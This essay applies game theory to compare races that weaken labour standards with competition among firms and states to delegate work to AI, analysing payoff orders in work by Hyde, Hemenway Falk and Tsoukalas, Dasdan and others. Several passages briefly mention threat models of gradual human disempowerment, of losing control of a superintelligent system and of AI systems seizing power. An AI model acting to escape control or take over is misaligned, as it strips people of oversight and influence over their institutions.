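# Labour-standard races and competition in AI delegation: how the payoffs compare

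## The two races, and the payoffs that tell one game from another

A labour-standard race is competition in which countries or firms weaken worker protections, or decline to raise them, to gain trade or investment. In AI delegation, firms, governments or armed forces hand AI systems work or decisions that people used to handle. People who worry about either tend to describe the same trap, in which everyone would prefer to keep the protection, or to keep people in the role, but would fall behind by doing so while rivals do otherwise. If the two traps are alike, remedies that work for one may work for the other. Whether they are alike depends on what each player gains and loses. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, provides a way to compare these gains and losses.

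Which game each race is depends on how a player's four possible payoffs are ranked, and there are three competing views. The first is that both races are prisoners' dilemmas, in which each player does best by undercutting the others, but all end up worse off than if none had. The second is that they are assurance games, in which players hold back as long as they trust the others to do the same. The third is that in each race one course is best for a player whatever rivals do, and following it doesn't leave everyone worse off.

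### A child-labour ban and a purchasing department

The legal scholar Alan Hyde (2004), in *A Stag Hunt Account and Defense of Transnational Labour Standards*, uses a simplified example of India, Pakistan and Bangladesh. All three would be richer in the long run if their children went to school instead of to work, because schooling builds skills and attracts better investment. But if only India and Pakistan made this change, some investors who want cheap child labour would go to Bangladesh. If India and Pakistan kept their children at work, Bangladesh would lose that investment to them by enforcing a ban alone.

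Something like this may have happened in Sialkot, a Pakistani centre of football manufacturing where women and children stitched the balls at home. After a public campaign, two UN agencies, UNICEF and the International Labour Organization, declared the industry free of child labour. Hyde found contradictory reports of what happened next. According to some, production moved to monitored stitching centres in Pakistan, and according to others, it moved to India under lower standards. He could not determine which account was right, and he thought nearly every attempt to enforce labour standards across borders suffered from the same lack of evidence.

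Suppose a grocery wholesaler employs buyers to choose suppliers, negotiate terms and decide how much stock to hold. It can delegate the ordering to an AI system or keep a buyer who checks and signs each order. If the system is quicker and cheaper, and two rival wholesalers already let it run unsupervised, the buyer's salary and the wait for a signature put the firm at a disadvantage. A defence ministry faces a similar choice when a rival state already lets software decide which intelligence reports reach a commander.

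Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that many such choices could add up to people gradually losing influence over economies, cultures and states, as institutions stop needing human work and judgement. This could happen without any AI system seizing power. They expect firms that insist on strict human oversight to fall behind firms that give it up.

Restraint here means keeping the protection or keeping people in the role, and defection means cutting the protection or delegating to AI. The term "defection" implies no blame, and a firm may have excellent reasons to delegate.

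### Four payoffs and four games

Two players, A and B, each choose once without seeing the other's choice. A player's payoff is T if it alone defects, R if both show restraint, P if both defect, and S if it alone shows restraint. The letters stand for temptation, reward, punishment and sucker, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* explains. In Hyde's example, T is what Bangladesh gets if it alone lets children work and collects the investment, and S is what it gets if it alone enforces a ban.

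Let T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. The units are arbitrary, and for telling the games apart only the order matters. A's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | B restrains | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B restrains, A gets 3 by restraining and 4 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by restraining and 1 by defecting. Defecting is therefore A's dominant strategy, meaning the choice with the higher payoff whatever the other player does, and the same is true for B. Both defect and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both restrained. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices from which no player gains by changing only its own. This game is the prisoners' dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher studied at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and its payoffs are ordered T > R > P > S. Unenforced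 promises of restraint do not change the outcome, because each player still gets 4 instead of 3 by breaking its word while the other keeps its own.

The game changes if T falls to 2 and the other payoffs stay the same. This could happen because foreign buyers boycott goods made by children, or because the AI system makes expensive mistakes that a rival's human buyers avoid. If B restrains, A now gets 3 by restraining and only 2 by defecting. If B defects, A still does better to defect, getting 1 rather than 0. Each player's best choice is to copy the other, so there are two equilibria: both restrain or both defect. Both players prefer the first. This is an assurance game, in which R > T and P > S.

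Although the order of the payoffs makes it an assurance game, their sizes determine how much trust the players need. Suppose A puts the probability that B will restrain at *p*. Restraining is worth *p*R + (1 − *p*)S to A on average, and defecting is worth *p*T + (1 − *p*)P. A does better to restrain when

*p* > (P − S) / [(P − S) + (R − T)].

The threshold is 1/(1 + 1), or 50 per cent, when T = 2, and rises to 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 91 per cent, when T = 2.9. So an assurance game can be nearly as hard to play well as a prisoners' dilemma if the payoff from defecting alone is almost as high as the payoff from mutual restraint.

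If P rises to 3.5 in the first set of numbers, the order becomes T > P > R > S, which game theorists call deadlock. Defecting is still dominant, but the players no longer face a dilemma, because they each get 3.5 from mutual defection and would get only 3 from mutual restraint.

Finally, take T = 2 and S = 1.5, with R = 3 and P = 1 as at the start. Restraint yields 3 rather than 2 if the other player restrains, and 1.5 rather than 1 if the other player defects. This is the harmony game, where R > T and S > P, and mutual restraint is the only equilibrium.

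| Game | T | R | P | S | Equilibria | What could help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoners' dilemma | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Both defect | Changed incentives |
| Assurance game | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Both restrain, or both defect | Assurance that the others will restrain |
| Deadlock | 4 | 3 | 3.5 | 0 | Both defect | Nothing that an agreement among the players can supply |
| Harmony | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1.5 | Both restrain | No agreement needed |

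Another game is chicken, where T > R > S > P. Mutual defection gives each player the worst payoff, so each wants to defect only if the other cooperates.

Michael Chwe, in a passage that Hyde quotes, explains the difference between changed incentives and assurance through motives. Solving a free-rider problem requires giving people a new reason to cooperate, such as a penalty or the prospect of losing a partner's cooperation later. In a coordination problem, each person already wants to cooperate when everyone else does. A treaty with inspections but no penalties could therefore be enough in an assurance game. In a prisoners' dilemma, the same treaty would reveal violations without removing the incentive to commit them.

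### From two players to many

The assurance game goes back to the economist Amartya Sen's work on how much a society ought to save, in *Isolation, Assurance and the Social Rate of Discount* (1967). Sen compared two games with many players, which Hammond restates in *Isolation, Assurance and Rules* (2008). In the first, which Sen called the isolation paradox, defecting is dominant for every player, though all would prefer universal restraint. With two players, this is the prisoners' dilemma. In the second, the assurance problem, restraint is a player's best choice if and only if all the others restrain. Other writers call this structure a stag hunt, after Rousseau's hunters, who need one another to catch a deer but may each run off after a passing hare. Hyde applies the stag hunt to labour standards.

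Under Sen's condition, a single defector makes defection the best choice for everyone else. That is a demanding condition for twenty exporting countries, and more so for two thousand wholesalers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a looser game, in which the shared benefit appears once enough players restrain themselves. A player whose own restraint would tip the balance does best to restrain, while one who expects far too few others to join, or more than enough, does best to defect. The group can settle with everyone defecting, or with just enough players restraining themselves to reach the threshold and the rest defecting.

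How a defector gains also matters. The encyclopedia discusses the philosopher Philip Pettit's distinction between free riders, who enjoy a benefit that others provide, and foul dealers, who profit by hurting others. Both races look more like foul dealing. When Bangladesh wins investment by letting children work, India and Pakistan lose that investment, and a wholesaler that cuts its prices takes customers from those that still pay their buyers. A player that shows restraint is worse off with each rival that defects, and has more to fear than someone who only has to contribute a larger share to a common benefit.

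### Two questions that sort a case

The type of game depends first on whether defecting pays when the others restrain, and whether the players prefer mutual restraint to mutual defection. If both are true, the game is a prisoners' dilemma or chicken. If only the second is true, it is an assurance game or harmony. If only the first is true, it is deadlock. If neither is true, the players would still like everyone to defect, so an agreement on restraint offers them nothing, as in deadlock. The games in each pair differ in whether defecting pays when the others defect, which it does in a prisoners' dilemma and an assurance game but not in chicken or harmony.

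The political scientist Kenneth Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, gives a similar pair of tests for relations between states. States can gain from cooperating only if they prefer mutual restraint to mutual defection, and they need to coordinate only if they prefer defecting alone to restraining alone. The second test, which compares T with S, is slightly wrong. In the harmony numbers above, T is 2 and S is 1.5, but restraint is still dominant. A player never chooses between T and S, because the choice is between T and R if the rival restrains and between P and S if the rival defects. Comparing T with R avoids the problem.

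Behaviour alone will not answer these questions, because mutual defection is an equilibrium in the prisoners' dilemma, the assurance game and deadlock. An observer who sees ten countries all tolerating child labour, or ten firms all delegating to AI, has learned very little about which game they are in. The observer needs to know how the players would have fared under outcomes that did not occur. Wagner (1983), in *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation*, argues that the prisoners' dilemma and the stag hunt are usually inadequate models of international conflict. Oye turns this warning into a rule of thumb that observers of conflict should consider deadlock before asking why the parties missed a bargain, and observers of cooperation should consider harmony before asking how the parties resisted temptation. The advice applies with some force to both races, since writers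 often assume that a bargain was available.

Changes in payoffs can also change the game. Oye cites Robert Jervis's point that a hard prisoners' dilemma may turn into a stag hunt if the gains from cooperating rise relative to the gains from exploiting others. Lowering T from 4 to 2 above did this by reducing the gain from exploitation. A tariff on goods made by children could do the same, as could a liability rule that makes a firm pay for its AI system's errors. If either measure is strong enough, the remaining problem is trust.

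### Who is playing, and whose losses count

So far we have simplified by treating "Bangladesh" and "the wholesaler" as if they had preferences. Hyde assumes that governments favour whatever raises their population's living standards, provided nobody else loses. He acknowledges in a note that some do not. A kleptocracy that skims money from unregulated foreign investment would lose from any agreement that drove the investment away. Hyde suggests that such a case is a prisoners' dilemma "or something else". By the definitions above it is deadlock, because in a prisoners' dilemma the players gain from mutual restraint. Hyde also repeats the economist Alan Krueger's story of asking a Pakistani finance minister at a Davos dinner whether child labour was a problem in his country. The minister said it was not and told him, "You can hire all the children you want", perhaps because he took Krueger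 for an investor.

By the same arithmetic, the game can depend on whose losses the payoffs include. Suppose that in the prisoners' dilemma example, 2.5 points of each country's loss under mutual defection fall on working children and their families. A government that counts those losses has P = 1. One that counts only export earnings and its own revenue has P = 3.5, which makes the game deadlock. (Its T also rises, but that doesn't change the game.) Two honest analysts could therefore disagree about which game a country is playing because only one of them counted these losses.

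In the wholesaler's case, the owners save the salaries that the buyers lose. Suppose every wholesaler delegates. If competition passes the whole saving on to shops and shoppers, the owners have paid for software and gained no advantage over one another. They may well prefer the old arrangement, which would make the game a prisoners' dilemma among owners. If the owners keep a good part of the saving, the game is deadlock, and they have no interest in an agreement to hold back. The buyers would like such an agreement in both cases, but they do not make the decision. Kulveit and colleagues are concerned that people would also lose general influence over the institutions they live under, a loss no firm would record in its accounts.

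Players may also have different payoffs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case in which defection is dominant for one player, while the other would show restraint if it could expect the same in return. The second player knows the first will defect, so it defects too, and both end up worse off than under mutual restraint. One exporter with a strong enough reason to keep children at work can thus lead others to abandon a ban they would gladly have kept. A firm determined to automate may have much the same effect on its rivals.

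Whether the players are firms or states also matters. A government can end a prisoners' dilemma among the wholesalers within its borders by passing a law that changes the payoffs for all of them. But the law may raise their costs relative to those of foreign competitors, which makes the government a player in a second game, among states, where no higher authority can pass a law for everyone.

### Building superintelligence and delegating to AI

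Most formal work on AI races is about a different race, the race to build superintelligence, an AI system that far exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. Katzke and Futerman (2024) analyse such a race between the United States and China in *The Manhattan Trap*. They accept for the sake of argument that the first state to succeed would gain a decisive advantage, a lead so large that rivals could no longer resist or catch up. They conclude that the race is an assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma.

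They argue that T, the payoff for racing alone, is lower than R, the payoff for mutual restraint. A state that races alone risks a pre-emptive attack from a frightened rival, loss of control over the system, and a dangerous concentration of power at home. These dangers all follow from the assumption that the system would be powerful enough to overwhelm a nuclear-armed state. A wholesaler that lets software order tinned tomatoes faces none of them. Its T may well be above its R, and the case against racing to superintelligence does not show otherwise.

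Katzke and Futerman argue that a decisive advantage requires a sudden leap in military capability. If AI instead spreads gradually through economies, as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did, other states can adopt it too and keep rough military parity. They also expect arms control for AI in general to fail, because military and civilian uses are nearly impossible to tell apart and both will be widespread. A superintelligence project, by contrast, would need enormous data centres that rivals could see, and no economy would depend on it before it was finished. So even if delegation were an assurance game, the players would find it harder to assure one another of their restraint than they would in a superintelligence race.

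*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the gradual scenarios, also separates them from older accounts in which AI systems rapidly seize control. The two overlap, since a laboratory that hands its own research to AI systems is delegating in order to build. But a model of two states racing towards one decisive invention doesn't describe the wholesaler or the ministry, and its conclusions apply to them only if someone shows that their payoffs fall in the same order.

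## The case that both are prisoners' dilemmas

The labour version of this argument is at least as old as the International Labour Organization. Its founders wrote in the preamble to its 1919 constitution that a nation that fails to adopt humane labour conditions is an obstacle to other nations that want to improve theirs. This is a claim that P > S, which isn't enough on its own for a prisoners' dilemma.

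In *Global Labor Standards*, the economist Heintz (2002) summarises a common argument for international standards. In this argument, global markets reward a country that lets its standards slip with higher profits and a better competitive position, so T > R. No country can raise its standards alone without risking that position, so P > S. All countries therefore settle on the same low standards, even if this leaves social welfare below what it could be, so R > P. Heintz calls this the typical prisoner's dilemma.

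Common standards (R) are better than none (P) because unregulated work does harm that employers do not bear. Heintz cites Karl Polanyi, who thought that leaving work entirely to the market would damage health, families, communities and craft skills. Opponents of global standards dispute this ranking. A country with many low-skilled workers and few other advantages could lose jobs under common standards, so its government might prefer that no country had them, which would make the game a deadlock rather than a prisoners' dilemma.

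Some supporters of labour standards unintentionally undermine the claim that T > R by arguing that better conditions make workers more productive. If they do, a country could gain by protecting its workers even if its rivals did not. As Heintz notes, these supporters then have to explain why employers haven't already adopted standards that would pay for themselves.

### Whether exporting countries undercut one another

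In *Global Value Chains and Labor Standards*, Im and McLaren (2023) asked how governments would set standards if they cared only about their own citizens. In their model, many countries divide up the tasks in making a single product, and each task goes wherever it costs least. Better working conditions, such as longer breaks or a cooler workshop, make a job more pleasant but increase the labour each task takes. They set aside improvements that also raise productivity, because those involve no trade-off. In a country that does not trade, workers bear the whole cost, so conditions that add 1 per cent to the labour each task needs lower wages by 1 per cent.

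In a country that trades, foreign buyers pay part of the cost, because slower work makes the country's labour scarcer and raises the price of what its workers produce. With *N* identical countries, the wage falls by only *ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*N* per cent, where *ρ*, between 0 and 1, is higher when one country's workers can more easily replace another's. If *ρ* is 0.75, the wage falls by 0.875 per cent with two countries and by 0.775 per cent with ten. Each government therefore has a reason to demand better conditions than it would without trade. Trade also raises incomes, and people with higher incomes want better conditions.

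Im and McLaren conclude that governments set overly strict standards. In their model, employers compete for workers, so they offer the most efficient mix of pay and conditions even without regulation. Governments set stricter standards than this mix implies, partly at one another's expense. This is nearly the opposite of the trap that the ILO's founders described, because in this model strict standards harm other countries, and all countries would gain if they all relaxed their standards a little.

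Im and McLaren find something like a race to the bottom when they consider one rich country and several poor ones whose workers are perfect substitutes. Each additional poor country drives down the others' wages and makes it harder for their governments to pass costs abroad. Standards fall towards the level a closed economy would choose, but never below it. Im and McLaren think competition from China weakened Mexico's standards while closer trade with the United States strengthened them, but they say nobody can prove causation in such a case. They also cite research on South Korea, where minimum wages rose suddenly in 2017 and 2018. Korean firms with foreign affiliates moved some production abroad, but only to subsidiaries elsewhere in East Asia, which fits the idea that countries compete mainly with others like themselves.

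The claim that standards are too strict depends on the assumption that unregulated employers provide the right conditions. If workers cannot judge whether a building is safe, or have no other employer to turn to, employers may provide too little safety, and a stricter law may just correct this. But governments would still have an incentive to pass costs abroad, and the prisoners' dilemma argument does not account for it.

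Chau and Kanbur (2001), in *The Race to the Bottom, From the Bottom*, had earlier reached a less one-sided conclusion. They studied poor countries that compete to sell to rich ones. In one of their examples, five countries, including Pakistan and India, supplied 96.9 per cent of the footballs imported by the United States. In their model, two large exporters and many small ones each choose a high or a low standard. The high standard benefits workers directly but reduces output. A large exporter gets some compensation, because selling less raises the price of everything it still sells. A small exporter has no noticeable effect on the price, so it always chooses the low standard.

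Chau and Kanbur therefore describe a race to the bottom as "possible but not inevitable". The outcome depends largely on how prices in the importing countries respond to changes in supply. In some markets, low standards elsewhere make a high standard less attractive to a large exporter, so a large group of small exporters pulls standards down. The same mechanism lets high standards spread, which is closer to an assurance game. In other markets, low standards elsewhere give a large exporter more reason to keep its own standard high. They think the two responses are equally likely in principle, and that only evidence about a particular product can show which applies.

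The relative size of the two large exporters also matters. The larger one is more likely to keep a high standard, because flooding the market would depress its own prices more. An agreement to raise standards is most likely to be worthwhile if the two are about equal in size. If one is much larger, it already behaves rather like a monopolist and has little to gain from an agreement. Low standards are therefore a dominant strategy for small exporters, but for large ones only in some markets.

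Chau and Kanbur also argue that the effect of an importing country's tariff depends on whether the country can change it later. A fixed tariff reduces the revenue from undercutting, so large exporters become more likely to keep high standards. But if the importing country can adjust its tariff after exporters have chosen their standards, it will use the tariff to capture the higher prices that high standards brought them. Because exporters expect this, they have less reason to adopt high standards.

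### Layoffs and lost customers

In both models, the outcome depends on how much of the effect of a country's choice falls on that country. Heintz describes an argument about spending that has the same feature. If wages rose everywhere, workers would spend more, and the world economy might grow faster. A small country that raises wages alone pays the full cost, but its workers may spend much of the extra money on imports, and its exports become harder to sell.

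Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, apply similar reasoning to AI delegation. Their model is about firms that replace workers with AI systems, and has nothing to do with building superintelligence. It contains *N* identical firms in one industry. A task costs *w* if a person does it and *c* if an AI system does it, so automating it saves

*s* = *w* − *c*.

(This small *s* is unrelated to the payoff S.) Each automated task costs one worker a job. The worker recovers a fraction *η* of the lost wage through new work or benefits. Workers spend a fraction *λ* of their income on the industry's own product, so each automated task reduces the industry's sales by

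*ℓ* = *λ*(1 − *η*)*w*.

The firms share the industry's sales equally. The firm that automates the task therefore loses only *ℓ*/*N*, and its rivals lose the rest. Automating pays if

*s* > *ℓ*/*N*.

This condition does not depend on what rivals do. Their layoffs reduce the firm's revenue by the same amount whether or not it automates, so automating is its dominant strategy. But if every firm automates, each saves *s* per task and loses the full *ℓ*, because its rivals' layoffs also reduce its revenue. If *s* is smaller than *ℓ*, they all earn less than if none had automated.

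Suppose there are ten firms, a worker costs 100 per task and an AI system costs 60. Workers spend 80 per cent of their income on the industry's product, and those who lose their jobs recover 30 per cent of their wages. Then *s* is 40 and *ℓ* is 0.8 × 0.7 × 100, or 56, of which the automating firm bears 5.6. The table gives one firm's change in profit per task, compared with a world in which nobody automates:

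| | The other nine keep their workers | The other nine automate |
|---|---|---|
| **The firm keeps its workers** | R = 0 | S = −50.4 |
| **The firm automates** | T = 34.4 | P = −16 |

This is a prisoners' dilemma, with T > R > P > S, provided that *s* lies between *ℓ*/*N* and *ℓ*. If *s* is larger than *ℓ*, the owners are better off when everyone automates, and the game is deadlock. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's illustrative numbers, *s* = 0.7*w* and *ℓ* = 0.35*w*, would make it deadlock.

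The choice is all or nothing only if every task is equally easy to automate. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also consider the more realistic case in which each further task is harder to automate than the last. Firms then usually automate only some tasks, but more than they would if they decided together. As long as some automation is in their joint interest and they stop short of automating everything, the excess is *ℓ*(1 − 1/*N*)/*k*, where *k* measures how quickly the difficulty increases. The excess is larger in industries with more firms and zero for a monopolist, which bears all the lost sales itself. Chau and Kanbur's large exporters hold back for a similar reason.

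In this basic version, a firm that keeps its workers has higher costs than its rivals but doesn't lose customers to them. In an extended version, an AI system produces more per task than a person, so firms have another reason to automate: a firm that does can sell more and take a larger share of the market. When all the firms automate, their shares return to where they started. The paper calls this a Red Queen effect, after the Lewis Carroll character who has to run to stay in the same place. This part of the model is the most like the competition for investment between exporting countries, since each firm is trying to take market share from the others.

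### Why talking doesn't help, and what a tax would do

All the firms in the model foresee the loss. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that discussing it would change nothing, because each firm gains by automating whether or not the others keep their promises not to. In the example, a firm that fully trusts its nine rivals to keep their promises still earns 34.4 more per task by automating.

The paper gives several reasons why a voluntary agreement would be hard to sustain even if firms dealt with one another repeatedly. Each firm does a little damage to many others, so no single pair has much to negotiate about. Rivals cannot easily observe how much a firm has automated. And much of the investment is irreversible, so punishing a firm later doesn't undo it.

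A binding agreement among some of the firms could help, but each firm would want the others to join while it stayed out. If eight of the ten agreed not to automate, they would each lose 11.2 per task because of the two outsiders, instead of the 16 they lose when everyone automates. The outsiders would gain 28.8. In the version where tasks get progressively harder to automate, the paper shows that a coalition takes into account only its own members' losses, so it automates too much unless it includes every firm.

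Negotiations between a firm and its own workers don't solve the problem either. Severance pay makes layoffs more expensive and replaces some of the lost spending, but rival firms, which are not part of the negotiation, bear most of the remaining damage. Neither a universal basic income nor a tax on profits affects the decision to automate. A universal basic income raises sales by the same amount whatever a firm does, and a tax on profits reduces the profit from automating and from holding back in the same proportion.

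The authors therefore propose a tax on each automated task, equal to the loss that falls on other firms:

*τ* = *ℓ*(1 − 1/*N*).

In the example, the tax is 50.4. Automating a task then changes the firm's profit by 40 − 5.6 − 50.4, or −16, so the firm has no reason to automate. This is the same amount each firm loses when all of them automate. Economists call this a Pigouvian tax, after Arthur Pigou, who proposed charging people for the harm they do to others. To collect it, the government would need to know how much each firm has automated. The authors think payroll records, procurement audits and mandatory reporting could provide an estimate.

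They concede that a country which imposed the tax alone might drive automation abroad, and that it might need an international agreement or a border charge. Governments therefore face the problem that the ILO's founders described, since an automation tax is a form of labour protection and a country that adopts it alone may lose business to countries that don't.

### One industry, identical firms and owners who spend nothing

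The example's numbers favoured a prisoners' dilemma, because few workers spend 80 per cent of their income on their own industry's product. Suppose the buyers at a grocery wholesaler spend 15 per cent of theirs on groceries and would recover 30 per cent of their wages after a layoff. Then *ℓ* is only 10.5 for a wage of 100, and the game among wholesalers is a prisoners' dilemma only if the AI system costs more than 89.5 per cent of the buyer's wage. If it costs less, the owners prefer that everyone automates.

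Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that looking at a single industry understates the problem, because laid-off workers spend less on everything. They are right about the total damage, but most of it falls on firms in other industries, so an agreement among wholesalers would do little for the wholesalers themselves. *ℓ* is large only if we treat the whole economy as one market, with *λ* including nearly everything workers spend. A prisoners' dilemma is then more plausible, but the players are all the firms in the economy. That many firms could not reach a private agreement, which strengthens the argument for a tax.

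The result can be weaker if firms differ. Suppose one of the ten firms in the example has an AI system that costs 30 per task instead of 60. When everyone automates, it saves 70 and loses 56, so it comes out 14 ahead and has no interest in an agreement. A firm with four-fifths of the industry's sales would bear 44.8 of the 56 lost on each task, which is more than the 40 it saves, so it would keep its workers even while smaller rivals automated. The authors expect more realistic versions of their model to reveal a larger problem, but these examples suggest that differences between firms could also make it smaller.

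The assumption that owners spend nothing on the industry's product matters less. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also work out what happens if owners spend some of their profits on it. If owners spend half, automating in the example is dominant with more than 1.8 firms, compared with 1.4 before, so the ten firms still automate and still lose by it. When *s* is smaller than *ℓ*, automation reduces total profits, so owners have less to spend and cannot make up for the lost sales.

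The calculation includes the losses of owners and workers but leaves out a gain to other buyers. In the basic model, the industry produces the same quantity of goods however much it automates, so when laid-off workers spend less, the price falls and other buyers get more for their money. The game can still be a prisoners' dilemma for the owners, but it would be wrong to conclude that everyone is worse off.

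The authors suggest looking for industries in which profits fall during mass layoffs, since cost-cutting technology would normally raise profits. They say layoffs have not yet reached the scale and speed needed for this test. They also say they have identified a vulnerability in the economy rather than a current crisis.

### Dasdan's single framework

Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, argues more directly that competition over working hours and the governance of AI have an identical mathematical structure. His labour case is about firms that fail to shorten hours as productivity rises. His AI case is mainly about building human-level or superintelligent systems and doesn't address delegation to AI.

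He lists five conditions for what he calls a structural tragedy:

- several players decide independently
- each chooses between restraint and defection, and defection harms the others
- defection pays each player more whatever the others do
- every player prefers universal restraint to universal defection
- something prevents the players from enforcing an agreement

The first four describe a prisoners' dilemma with any number of players. The fifth concerns possible remedies and does not affect the order of the payoffs.

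Dasdan starts with John Maynard Keynes's 1930 prediction that people would eventually work about fifteen hours a week. Output per hour has since risen about eightfold, but people still work far more than that. In Dasdan's model, a firm whose workers become more productive can either shorten their hours and produce the same amount, or keep their hours and produce more. A firm that produces more takes a larger share of the market. If every firm produces more, their shares stay the same and their workers gain no leisure.

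Whether expansion is dominant depends on how much the market is worth relative to labour costs. Suppose two equal firms both double their productivity. A firm that expands alone raises its market share from a half to two-thirds. If its rival has already expanded, it raises its share from a third to a half. Either way, it gains a sixth of the market but keeps paying for hours it could have cut, which cost half its original labour bill. Expansion is therefore dominant only if the market is worth more than three times one firm's original labour bill. Dasdan assumes the gain exceeds the cost because firms have usually expanded. But players can also end up defecting together in an assurance game or deadlock, so this pattern doesn't show that the game is a prisoners' dilemma.

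Dasdan's argument that everyone would prefer restraint also contains a mistake. He assumes that halving hours halves the firm's labour bill but leaves each worker's pay unchanged. These can't both be true of wages. If pay falls with hours, workers are giving up income for leisure and may not want to. If pay stays the same, the firm saves only its other hourly costs and has much less reason to prefer mutual restraint. Dasdan also holds the total value of the market fixed and leaves out what consumers gain from additional goods. The gain from universal restraint may therefore be much smaller than he claims, or nonexistent.

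He treats Europe as supporting evidence. Germans work about 1,350 hours a year and Americans about 1,800, and he interprets Germany's shorter hours as a costly and fragile exception to competitive pressure. They could equally be evidence that the pressure is weaker than his model implies, since Germany has kept them while trading heavily with countries that work longer.

### What the index measures

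Dasdan rates each of the five conditions as low, medium, high or extreme, and gives these ratings the values 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000. To get his "Tragedy Index", he multiplies the five values and takes the fifth root, which is the same as averaging the number of zeros in the values and raising 10 to that power. He correctly calculates the index as 251 for working hours, where the values have 12 zeros in total (10 to the power of 12/5), and 3,981 for AI governance, where they have 18 (10 to the power of 18/5).

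| Case | Players | Harm to others | Incentive to defect | Shared loss | Difficulty of enforcement | Total zeros | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working hours | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 12 | 251 |
| Bank runs | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 15 | 1,000 |
| Nuclear rivalry | 1 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 15 | 1,000 |
| Current AI competition | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 16 | 1,585 |
| Human-level AI or superintelligence | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 18 | 3,981 |

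For current AI competition, Dasdan gives an index of about 1,000, but his ratings produce 1,585.

Dasdan's index adds little to the ratings, which are his own judgements, and he admits that multiplying by ten at each step is somewhat arbitrary. If each step doubled the value instead, with the four ratings worth 2, 4, 8 and 16, working hours would score 5.3 and AI governance 12.1. AI governance would still rank higher, but its score would be a little over twice that of working hours instead of sixteen times. Dasdan also writes that governing transformative AI is orders of magnitude harder than managing nuclear rivalry, climate change or bank runs, but his scores of 3,981 and 1,000 differ by a factor of about four, which is less than one order of magnitude.

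His treatment of bank runs is a more serious problem. He includes them among the cases that satisfy all five conditions, so withdrawing money should be a depositor's best choice whatever the others do. But he says depositors withdraw because they fear that others might. A depositor who expects everyone else to leave their money in a sound bank has no reason to withdraw. This makes a bank run an assurance game, which is why deposit insurance can stop one by reassuring depositors. If the framework classifies a bank run as a prisoners' dilemma, we cannot use it to tell which of the two games labour standards or AI resemble.

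Dasdan calls this a preliminary working paper and asks for criticism. It has not been peer reviewed, and he wrote it with the help of Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, though he takes responsibility for its errors. Neither fact refutes his argument, but a referee might have caught the errors above.

### The missing argument about AI

A RAND model of the United States and China, published in June 2026, also starts from a prisoners' dilemma that the two countries play once. Researchers can work out what follows from that order of payoffs, but they need separate evidence that the two countries' payoffs are in that order.

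Dasdan tries to defend the payoff order, at least for the race to build transformative AI. He argues that a player who holds back while others accelerate risks permanent obsolescence, and that a player who accelerates while others hold back could win a decisive lead. He cites the rapid growth of drone warfare in Ukraine as evidence. It is harder to show that a likely winner would prefer mutual restraint to the race. Dasdan answers that nobody knows in advance who will win, that a lead may not last, and that a winner who has rushed could lose control of the system. He thinks this last danger makes the expected value of winning negative, even for the winner.

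That answer could undermine the other half of his case. If a country that races alone faces the same danger, T could be lower than R, and the race would be an assurance game, as Katzke and Futerman conclude from similar dangers. Dasdan could reply that a country racing alone doesn't need to hurry and can be more careful. The race would again be a prisoners' dilemma if that care reduced the danger enough to raise T above R, but he doesn't estimate how much safer a lone racer would be.

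## The case that both are assurance games

Both races are assurance games only if mutual restraint has a higher payoff than defecting alone (R > T). Hyde claims this holds for labour standards, and Katzke and Futerman claim it holds for the race to build superintelligence. Their reasons are very different, and neither was meant to apply to firms and ministries that hand ordinary work to AI.

### Hyde's hunters

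Hyde reduces Rousseau's hunt to two hunters, A and B, with A's payoff first:

| | B hunts stag | B hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **A hunts stag** | 2, 2 | 0, 1 |
| **A hunts hare** | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

Here R is 2, T and P are both 1, and S is 0. A hare is worth 1 whatever the other hunter does, which makes it the safe choice. By the formula given earlier, a hunter should go after the stag if the other is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same.

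In Hyde's example of India, Pakistan and Bangladesh, the stag is the prosperity that follows when all three send their children to school. The hare is the foreign investment that a country can attract by letting its children work. Hyde calls his payoffs crude and ad hoc. In *Getting China into the Game* (2022), he returns to the model, describes it as a thought experiment and metaphor, and doesn't derive equations from it.

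If labour standards are a stag hunt, a ban needs no penalties once all three countries trust one another to keep it. Penalties might still help them adopt the ban by making each country more confident that the others would comply. But Hyde thinks harsh or arbitrary penalties could destroy the trust the ban depends on, and he doesn't believe game theory can settle how severe they should be.

Cooperation can break down quickly because one defection gives the others a reason to follow. Hyde compares this to the collapse of the Afghan army in 2021. Each soldier preferred fighting to a Taliban victory as long as the others fought, but fighting alone was pointless. He thinks China has a similar influence over labour standards today. If China gained a trading advantage by undercutting everyone else's wages, it would be very hard to persuade India or Bangladesh to raise theirs.

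Hyde criticises the United States on the same grounds. When it imposes its own standards through trade law instead of joining common ones, other countries may conclude that everyone is looking after themselves. One of his examples is a prohibitive American tariff on Vietnamese catfish. Officials justified it by classifying Vietnam as a non-market economy and did not object to any particular labour practice, so Vietnam could not have escaped the tariff by treating its workers better.

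### Pairs succeed and large groups fail

Hyde's advice on how countries should negotiate comes mostly from laboratory experiments. Pairs playing a stag hunt nearly always reach the outcome that is best for both, but larger groups do not. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil ran sessions with 14 to 16 people, in which everyone's earnings depended on the lowest choice anyone made. After three rounds, every session had converged on the lowest possible choice. Knez and Camerer found that even groups of six routinely ended up at the worst equilibrium.

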